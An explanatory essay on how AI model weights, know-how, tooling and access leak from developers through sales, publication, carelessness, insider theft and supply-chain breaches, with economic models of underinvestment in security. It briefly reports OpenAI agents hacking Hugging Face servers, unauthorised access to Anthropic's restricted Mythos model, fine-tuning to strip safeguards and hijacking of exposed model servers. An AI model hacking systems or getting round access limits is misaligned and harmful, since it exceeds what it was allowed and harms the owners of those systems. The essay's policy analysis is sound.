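# How commercial incentives spread dual-use AI know-how and model weights

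## What can leak from an AI developer, and what counts as leakage

Commercial leakage is the spread of sensitive technology through a firm's own sales, partnerships, publications, staff or weak protection, with profit as the main motive. State-led proliferation is its spread because a government decides to supply it or organises its acquisition. The AI firms concerned are developers that train large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Moonshot, together with chipmakers and the suppliers that serve both. None of them can do business without some knowledge getting out. A developer, for example, has to show its model to customers, brief its partners and hire people who will later work elsewhere. Much of what gets out this way is harmless, except possibly to the firm itself.

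Dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also serve military, intelligence or criminal ends. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, is an example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access so that they could check their own code, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The same search can help a company repair its product or an attacker break into it, so a safeguard that stops the attacker tends to stop the defender too. After OpenAI agents hacked the servers of the platform Hugging Face, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The second *International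 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses in which AI companies found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in their operations.

Four things can leave an AI developer: a model's weights, the know-how behind it, the tooling around it, and access to a running copy. They differ in what a recipient can do with them immediately and what else the recipient must already have to use them.

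### Weights and access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training, which determine its output for any input. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, distinguishes closed-weight from open-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through a website or programming interface, while an open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download.

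Anyone who has a model's weights can use it at once without doing their own research, provided they have the hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model means holding most or all of the weights in the memory of several high-end AI chips, which the recipient must own or rent. The recipient can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and it can be used to teach a model a new language or to remove its safeguards.

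A weight file is only numbers, so it can be copied perfectly. The copy behaves exactly as the original does and does not depend on the owner to keep working. The owner still has the original, so no missing file alerts them to the copying. For the same reasons, a model cannot be recalled once it has been copied. A hosting site can take a file down, but as NTIA pointed out, people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. Mistral, a French developer, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. However, very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands, so it may still be possible to stop large-scale use of a model.

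Access to a running model gives away much less than the weights do. The recipient sends requests and receives answers while the weights stay where they are. This takes only an account or a stolen key and an internet connection, and someone else pays for the chips. Attackers already exploit this. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected model servers and then uses them to plan break-ins.

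The provider can monitor prompts and answers, refuse some requests and close the account. Access is therefore the only one of the four that a firm can take back, provided it notices the leak. It may not notice quickly. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, still had access later that month and had not used it for attacks. Closing an account also does nothing about what a user has already taken away. The user still knows about any software flaws they found, and a rival can train its own model on saved answers, a practice called distillation.

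### Know-how and tooling

Know-how is the methods, code, design choices and experience that people use to build or run models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the central part "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques or design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. Some apply before or during training, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it.

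Stolen know-how gives a thief a better way to make models, which they can reuse for each new model, though they can't run it directly as they could stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who acquired two years' worth of other people's methods would need about an eighth of the computing power, which could make up for a good deal of missing hardware. The trend may well be faster or slower now, and it is an average over many methods, of which any one theft would capture a few.

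The saving helps only a recipient who already has the chips, data and engineers to carry out the method, though a recipient without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped. The RAND team makes an exception for techniques applied after training, which are often cheap and simple enough that a small group, or even one person, could use them to strengthen an open-weight model.

Some of this know-how is tacit, meaning people have it but haven't written it down. An engineer who has sat through many failed training runs has learned which warning signs matter, and that knowledge may not be in any file on the company's servers. Stolen documents may therefore be incomplete, and a rival that wants the whole method may have to hire the engineer, who can resign to join it.

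Other know-how can be stated in a sentence or two. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. When the team asked 20 experts to judge the ways an outsider might obtain such ideas, the experts worried most about people, especially employees who say too much in conversation or in conference talks. This is expert judgement, not a count of actual losses, which would be hard to make because casual remarks aren't logged.

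Tooling is the software needed to design chips or to train, run or adapt models. On 31 March 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, appeared on a public site for sharing software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that about 500,000 lines leaked. This code was the "harness", the program around the model that tells it how to use other software and sets limits on its behaviour. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own product, or build a similar one around another model. The leak did not include Claude's weights, and a harness does nothing without a model. Training code likewise needs chips and data, and chip-design software needs skilled designers and a factory willing to make the chips.

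Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reasonably count harnesses as insights, since a careful reader can learn from source code how the firm solved its problems. It still helps to distinguish tooling from know-how, because a finished program can be used immediately, without the implementation work that a method requires.

The kinds of leak overlap in practice, and one can lead to another. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The Claude Code source contained new evidence of an unreleased model. According to Bloomberg, the Discord group guessed where Mythos was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a supplier of training data to AI developers. The people guarding those details would have had little reason to expect them to help someone reach Anthropic's most restricted model.

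### How it gets out

"Leakage" suggests an accident, yet two of the five ways out of a firm are things the firm does on purpose.

The most ordinary route is lawful sale. A developer is paid to provide access, license software, place a copy of its model with a partner or help a customer get a system working. The technology then reaches the buyer and everyone the buyer gives access to, which may include an end user the seller has never met. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that although Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 40 companies, thousands of people could probably still reach it. "It was bound to happen," he said of the leak. The figure is his estimate, but the same reasoning applies to any partner programme, including a defensive one like this. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, each of which would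 first have to meet its security requirements.

Deliberate publication goes further, since the firm gives up all control over who receives the material. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. The motives for publishing are partly commercial, since it can win users and attention for a firm that trails the leaders. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. They may be right, though some of them also stand to gain, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run such models.

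Careless loss is different because nobody in the firm wants it. Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code by uploading it along with the finished program. Within hours, people had copied all of it to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), so deleting the original could achieve very little. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had bypassed the normal checks, which Anthropic denied. An early version of the same product had exposed its code in February 2025, so the fault probably lay more in the process than in one person's mistake. The rush to ship software may have contributed, but neither account settles that.

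Insider theft starts from access the firm granted. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* covers an October 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Prosecutors did not say what he meant to do with the recordings, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights or source code. Other cases do have a commercial side. In a lawsuit, OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware when he returned to Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. The files concerned devices, not models, but a rival's job offer would create the same incentive to take either.

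Outsiders often steal from AI developers through the software and suppliers the developers rely on. The hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in a free software package that many developers use, then offered to sell what it said was Mistral's internal code for training and running models for $25,000. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core code repositories were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mercor, a data supplier, was breached in the same way through a different package. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed the training methods of several leading developers, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. RAND grades defences from SL1 (against amateurs) to SL5 (against the most capable states), and its experts considered this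 kind of attack feasible even for amateurs.

Commercial motives drive sales and a good part of publication. They do not drive carelessness or theft, but they can make both easier when firms rush releases, add suppliers and partners, or delay spending on security. A theft counts as commercial leakage if the firm lost its code because it chose to save money on protection, but not if it had guarded the code well. The thief's motive does not matter, so the fact that TeamPCP clearly wanted money does not make its theft commercial leakage. Outsiders will seldom know enough about a firm's decisions to tell whether it lost the code by saving on protection or despite guarding it well.

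Government involvement can be just as hard to establish. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Knowing about the distillation is not the same as organising it, and the companies' pursuit of better products is enough to explain it unless evidence emerges that officials directed the work.

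## Why firms protect sensitive AI less than the public would want

A firm that holds valuable AI technology normally decides how much to spend on protecting it by weighing that spending against its own losses from a leak. Part of the harm from a leak falls on others, such as a hospital that criminals break into with the help of a leaked model. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. A firm that ignores this harm will spend too little on security and agree to too many risky sales, even if it manages its own affairs well.

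### How much security a firm will buy

The usual starting point is a model by two researchers at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, imagined a firm with one body of information to guard, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. In their notation, v is the chance that an attack would succeed if the firm added no security, z is the extra money it spends, and S is the chance of success that remains afterwards. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. One of their formulas for S is

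S = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how much safety the money buys. The firm picks the z that makes S·L + z, its expected loss plus its security bill, as small as possible. Each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, so at some point another dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar, and the firm should stop there. For this formula that happens at

z = ((vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

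In an invented example of a possible leak, an attack is certain, v is 0.4, β is 1 and α is 0.1 per $1m. The first $10m of spending halves the risk of a leak from 40% to 20%. Halving it again takes another $20m, and a third halving takes $40m more. If the firm itself would lose $1bn, it should spend about $53m, which leaves a 6.3% risk. If the leak would also cost outsiders $9bn, the best spending for the full $10bn loss is $190m, which leaves a 2% risk. The table gives the expected costs, to the nearest $10m.

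| Security spending | Risk of a leak | Firm's spending plus expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $400m | $3,600m | $4,000m |
| $53m (best for the firm) | 6.3% | $120m | $570m | $690m |
| $190m (best for everyone) | 2% | $210m | $180m | $390m |

The firm saves itself about $90m by stopping at $53m, but leaves outsiders with about $390m more in expected losses. Even so, its self-interest accounts for most of the improvement over doing nothing.

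Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of v times L, the loss it would expect with no extra security. They proved this for two classes of function, the one above and S = v^(αz+1). In the example, v times L is $400m, so the ceiling is about $147m. For functions with β = 1, they found a lower ceiling of 25%, or $100m. They left open whether the 1/e limit held for every function that met their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, with cases where the firm should spend up to half the expected loss, and close to all of it if one technical condition is relaxed.

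The argument about externalities still holds without the 1/e limit. It requires only that the best level of spending rises with the size of the loss, which Gordon and Loeb showed for every function that meets their conditions. Wherever protection is worth buying, a firm that counts only part of the loss will buy too little of it.

In Gordon and Loeb's second class of function, very leaky information can be so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing. Their example is a plan to sell part of a business, known to so many people that even mild secrecy may cost too much. A training method that a whole research team can describe from memory may be similar. In one of their numerical cases, with α at 0.00001 per dollar and $400,000 at stake, the firm spends nothing once v passes about 0.7. Suppose v is 0.9 and the loss to everyone is $4m, which is another invented figure. Spending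 about $1.3m would then be worthwhile and would cut the risk from 90% to about 24%, but a firm counting only its own $400,000 loss would still spend nothing.

Some of the model's simplifications matter a good deal for AI. Gordon and Loeb assume that security has no fixed costs, so a firm can always buy a little more. But protection against the most capable states probably comes in large, expensive pieces, and they note that a firm facing a big enough fixed cost will not invest. They also exclude catastrophic losses, which people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid, and say they did not intend the model for national or public assets. So if a leak could cause a disaster, $190m is probably too low. They also concede that there is no simple way to measure the probabilities. The model is much better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

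### When a sale adds risk

The same incentive affects sales. Take the same invented firm, with $1bn of its own at stake and $9bn of other people's. Suppose a customer wants a copy of the weights on its own servers, and the deal would earn the firm $50m in profit but raise the risk of a leak by one percentage point. In expectation, that extra risk costs the firm $10m and society as a whole $100m, so the firm gains $40m by signing. The firm would accept up to five points of extra risk for this deal, while the public, leaving aside the customer's benefit, would accept only half a point. If the deal were worth another $50m or more to the customer, the public might want it to go ahead despite the one-point risk, but neither the firm nor the customer has any reason to do that calculation.

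Competition for customers can make firms more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells its model to several competing firms. He found that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but that the developer may invest too little because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model. Tsoy considered errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, which hurt the reputation of the firm using the model, and left out catastrophic risks. A leak mostly hurts people who aren't customers of any of these firms, so competition probably gives firms less reason to prevent one.

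### Know-how that a buyer has to see first

Buyers of know-how can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as Arrow's information paradox, in 1962. Because of it, sellers have to give some of their know-how away to sell the rest.

Weights mostly escape the paradox, because a developer can let a customer try the model without handing over the file, though the customer might use the trial to distill the model. A training method is harder to sell this way. Suppose a start-up has found a cheaper way to train models and wants a larger developer to license it. The start-up can show test results, but the developer's engineers will want to know how the method works and whether it would work on their own systems. A good answer might give them most of what they would have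 paid for. If the idea is short enough to be overheard in a phone call, the start-up may be unable to reveal more than a hint without giving away the whole method.

The usual remedies only partly work. A confidentiality agreement can stop engineers who hear a start-up's idea from repeating it, but the start-up would struggle to prove later that they had used it. A patent would let the start-up explain the idea without losing its rights, but it would also publish the method, making it available to any state or criminal group willing to ignore patents. The start-up may be content with that because its income is still protected.

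### Many firms with the same secret

So far the firm has been alone with its secret. If several firms hold the same thing, any of them can let it out, and the least cautious one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked this out for people who want only the common good. Each person estimates the value of some action, such as publishing a discovery, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, each person has some chance p of wrongly thinking it a good idea, and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

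1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten firms each independently have a 10% chance of releasing something harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, where the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of it, four people are enough to bring the chance that one of them acts to about half. They also cite the design of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments are thought to have known and kept secret until the late 1970s. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

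In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the unilateralist's curse appears even though nobody acts out of self-interest. Commercial motives should make it worse, because a firm that ignores outsiders' losses will find more releases worthwhile. If that raised each firm's chance of releasing from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten firms deciding independently went ahead would rise from 65% to 89%. Commercial motives also undermine the remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose, which is to be more cautious the more others could act, because being the only one who wants to go ahead suggests a mistake. For a business, rivals' restraint is a reason to release, since the first firm to do so has the customers to itself.

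The 65% figure assumes that the ten firms judge independently. Firms that hire from the same pool and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all thought alike the figure would fall back to 10%. The formula suits a method that several developers know, or models of similar ability, better than a single firm's unique weights, which only that firm can release. If a release would do good, the curse disappears, because having more potential releasers makes the release more likely. Supporters of open weights think many model releases do good.

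When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing also warns that a serious incident involving any firm's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If careful firms suffer for a careless rival's accident, they benefit less from their own security spending.

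### Firms' own reasons to guard their secrets

However, AI developers have a commercial reason to guard their secrets even without outside pressure, because the secrets are what they sell. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could serve it at negligible extra cost. Managers evidently think about this risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions hackers working for states, insiders, and people who might take a job at Anthropic under a false identity. The public record is also fairly reassuring, at least for weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

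That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a theft can go unnoticed. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that victims never detect most attacks by states. He inferred this from leaked lists of American intelligence targets, most of which never appeared in public reports of breaches. A leak wouldn't prove that a firm had skimped on security either. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The US government had every reason to protect its designs, but Chinese attackers stole them through less secure contractors.

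Firms have strong reasons to protect themselves. In the worked example, those reasons justify cutting the risk from 40% to 6.3%, but not to 2%. The firm's interests also differ from the public's in several places.

A firm loses most when a competitor steals its model. A criminal gang that quietly uses a stolen model to plan break-ins takes no customers from the firm, but it may do more harm to everyone else than a competitor would.

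The firm's stake also shrinks quickly as it replaces its models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a stolen model that saved the thief $1bn in training would save only about $60m two years later. The danger to outsiders also falls once anyone can get an equally good model, but not necessarily as fast. If a power company is slow to fix its software, an old model that can find the flaws is still a threat to it. The same paper gives a reason to worry less about weight theft in general. If most of the cost of using a model lies in running it, a thief who uses it on a large scale still has to pay most of that cost, though a thief with only a handful of targets wouldn't need to use it on that scale.

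A company also can't lose more than it has. A start-up worth $200m has at most $200m at stake, whether a leak would cost the world $1bn or $100bn. For the same reason, fines can make a firm pay for losses to others only up to what the firm is worth.

Firms earn money from model weights only while customers are using them, and protecting the weights can slow the model's responses. Cloud providers can run a model inside a hardware enclave, a sealed part of the chip meant to keep even the operator out. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10–20% and say that most models run without enclaves as a result. If so, firms whose whole product is a weight file are protecting it less than they could in order to answer customers faster. Jain and colleagues are proposing a rival defence, so they have some reason to stress this gap in protection. They also point out that enclaves don't encrypt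 the weights in the chip's memory, which makes skipping enclaves seem somewhat less reckless.

Ladish thought the incentives might be enough to get firms to SL3 on RAND's scale of protection, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of a developer's budget. A firm that spent that much would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They call for public money for security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Some of them disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, which could profit from such spending. Still, their conclusion is what the model would predict.

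Some underspending may come from poor information rather than incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified information about threats that governments have. A firm that underestimates how likely an attack is will spend too little even if it cares about other people's losses as much as its own, so the remedy in that case is better information.

### What firms have given up

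The best evidence about how firms behave would be cases where they turned down money to keep sensitive technology from spreading. The clearest case where this cost a firm money is Anthropic's. Its terms already barred use of its services from China and some other places, but companies there were gaining access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) banned this on 4 September. The new rule bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from those places, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there.

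An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue of blocking sales to Chinese firms would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive later wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6bn, according to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the share filing, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A loss of $200m to $400m would be roughly 4% to 9% of that.

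Both figures come from the company, with no time period or method given. Amodei gave his during a public dispute with the US Department of War, when the figure helped show that Anthropic had made sacrifices for national security. But a company has little reason to tell the press that it is losing customers unless it is, so the loss was probably real and fairly large.

It is harder to say how much of the lost sales Anthropic accepted for other people's sake. The company said that Chinese-controlled firms could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and that their products might end up serving the military. Those harms would fall mostly on other people. It also said that such firms could use distillation to advance their own models and compete with American companies, which would hurt Anthropic itself. The rule therefore shows that a developer will give up a noticeable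 share of its sales when its own interest and the public's align, but it is weaker evidence about cases where they differ.

Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, though it could presumably have sold the model more widely. No public figure exists for the revenue it gave up. The company seems unwilling to delay when rivals would gain from the delay. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it won't slow its frontier development unless the rest of the industry slows down too. Lack of money is not the reason, since by his account the company had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

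Anthropic's IPO filing gives a fair picture of how a firm counts harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. CBS News does quote the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the law requires a prospectus to warn potential investors, so the filing lists harm to humanity as one of the risks to the business.

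## Technical support and design software sold to customers

A firm that struggles to sell a method can give it away with a product it can sell. Chipmakers and makers of chip-design software routinely do this. Their customers pay for the chip or the software, so the firms avoid Arrow's information paradox because they never have to price the method.

### How support passes on know-how

Suppose a developer has bought a few thousand AI chips. At first, a large model will run at only part of the advertised speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The developer's engineers can measure the waiting but may not know what causes it. The supplier's engineers know how the chip works internally and have probably seen other customers with the same problem. So the developer shows them its code or measurements, and they suggest changes, such as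 dividing the work among the chips differently. The developer keeps the changes that work.

When a chip supplier helps a customer speed up its code, the customer becomes likely to buy more chips, and the supplier learns something about what its next chip needs. The customer gets faster code and engineers who understand why it is faster, and they will keep that understanding if the supplier stops selling to them. The advice can also be harder to trace than a chip, which has a serial number and a customs record, because it may exist only in emails and people's memories.

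The Chinese developer DeepSeek faced problems of this kind when it trained its V3 model in 2024. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. V3 consists of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which work on any one piece of text. The experts are on different chips, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that moving data between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work so that the chips could calculate while the data was moving.

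DeepSeek also stored most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which in theory doubles the speed of calculation. But the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the results, which in one test caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total, after every 128 additions, to another part of the chip that adds more precisely.

DeepSeek's engineers describe these tricks as their own work, done in a training framework they had built "from the ground up", though a chipmaker's engineers would be well placed to suggest them. They also asked chipmakers for more precise addition and for a separate processor to move data, since that job had tied up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) develops these lessons into a longer set of proposals for future hardware, which Nvidia and its competitors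 can all read.

### What Nvidia's records show

Much of what is public about Nvidia's help comes from a congressional inquiry. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* reports that the US House Select Committee on China demanded copies of all communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek. On 28 January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary describing what Nvidia had handed over (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

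Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as saying that the relationship was meant "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". The flywheel is the idea that good software for Nvidia's chips attracts users, who buy more chips, which encourages people to write more software for them. Nvidia had also proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM", a ready-made package that lets a business run a model on Nvidia's chips. A popular model that runs well on Nvidia's hardware helps sell it, so Nvidia had a commercial reason to help. Nvidia made a similar point in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success had just cut its share price by 17%. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, it said that serving DeepSeek's users would take more of its chips.

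Moolenaar's most serious claim is that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek "achieve major training efficiency gains". He supports it with two phrases from Nvidia's records, one about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and the other about V3 needing only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (hours of running time on a single chip). Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's public report of December 2024, where "our" co-design means DeepSeek's. Most likely, someone at Nvidia copied them into an internal report. If so, they show that Nvidia was following DeepSeek's results, but not that it had produced them. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) nevertheless presents the co-design phrase as Nvidia's own description.

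Moolenaar quotes only fragments of the records, which may well describe the help in more detail. The sentence that connects Nvidia's staff to the efficiency gains is his summary. There is little doubt that Nvidia gave some help. Reuters reported separately that DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff, and Nvidia did not deny it in its reply to the letter. The company's comments were not about the technical support. It said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and that relying on American technology would make no sense for its military. According to SpaceDaily's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026), it added that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors.

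Moolenaar concedes that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" when Nvidia worked with it, and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. He writes that Nvidia treated it as a legitimate partner "deserving of standard technical support", and he does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. The documents cover 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The United States had restricted exports of the H800 by then, but Nvidia had sold it lawfully in China before the restrictions began in 2023.

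The link to the Chinese military is also an inference from later events. Moolenaar cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, on Chinese procurement records, and reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planners have begun using DeepSeek's models. He argues that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian firms impossible to tell from military ones. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any hospital, including a Chinese military one, could use them without DeepSeek's help. The reported uses are evidence that the military found the models useful, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek was working for it in 2024.

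### How much the help changed

DeepSeek's V3 took about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the totals as 2.788 million for V3 and 30.84 million for Llama, which was trained on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out earlier research and trial runs.

Most of the difference comes from the model's design. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 2,448 billion for Llama. This nearly tenfold reduction comes mainly from using only a few of the model's experts (subnetworks) at a time, a design DeepSeek had already used in V3's predecessor, V2.

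Nvidia's help is more likely to have affected how well the chips ran. Giving Nvidia all the credit for overlapping calculation with data movement and for using 8-bit numbers, contrary to DeepSeek's account, puts a rough upper limit on the value of that help. Moving data took about as long as calculating, so doing one after the other would have doubled the training time. Using 16-bit numbers could have doubled the calculating time, and perhaps the moving time too. V3 would then have needed three or four times as many GPU-hours, or about 8 to 11 million, which is still only about a third of Llama's total. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, the cost would have risen from $5.6m to between $17m and $22m.

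The delay would have mattered more than the money. The same 2,048 chips would have been in use for about six or seven months instead of two. A firm that can buy more chips can shorten the delay, but DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". For such a firm, better tuning is a partial substitute for the chips the US government is trying to withhold. This is the most persuasive part of Moolenaar's case, and it holds even if DeepSeek was a purely civilian company.

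The real contribution was probably well below the ceiling. DeepSeek's engineers were writing custom instructions at a level below Nvidia's usual programming tools, which suggests that they needed less help than most customers. Such advice may also be losing value. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools are cutting the time it takes to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". Moolenaar quotes Nvidia materials that describe using DeepSeek's R1 model to write code for Nvidia chips automatically.

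### What DeepSeek kept

Some of what DeepSeek learned on Nvidia's chips is useful on other companies' chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a large computing system from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. It explains how DeepSeek ran its models on H800s, including how the company spread the experts across chips and kept spare copies of them, and calls these methods "valuable references" for running the same models on Huawei's system. The fix for imprecise addition would be less useful there because it works around a flaw in one generation of Nvidia chips. It isn't known how much Nvidia's engineers contributed to any of this, and DeepSeek had published much of it anyway.

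In February 2026 DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a head start of several weeks to prepare for its V4 model, and did not show it to Nvidia or AMD. Developers normally show new models to the big chipmakers early, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, and Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek had not. DeepSeek still seems to want Nvidia's chips, since a senior US official told Reuters that it had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips in China, apparently in breach of export controls.

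In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly been given conditional approval by the Chinese government*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the United States gains when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American technology. In July 2026 he also urged Washington not to ban Chinese open models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable. If Nvidia had refused to help in 2024, DeepSeek might have turned to Huawei sooner, and Nvidia would have learned less about DeepSeek's work. The V4 episode suggests that support does little to keep customers loyal. But years of tightening export controls had given DeepSeek good reason to look for another supplier, however helpful Nvidia had been.

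### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, California, sells the software and specialised hardware that engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacturing. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break US export controls. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) includes a long statement of facts that Cadence admits are true, so this case depends much less on inference than Nvidia's does.

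Cadence's customer was the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. The university had used American parts to build supercomputers that the US government believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

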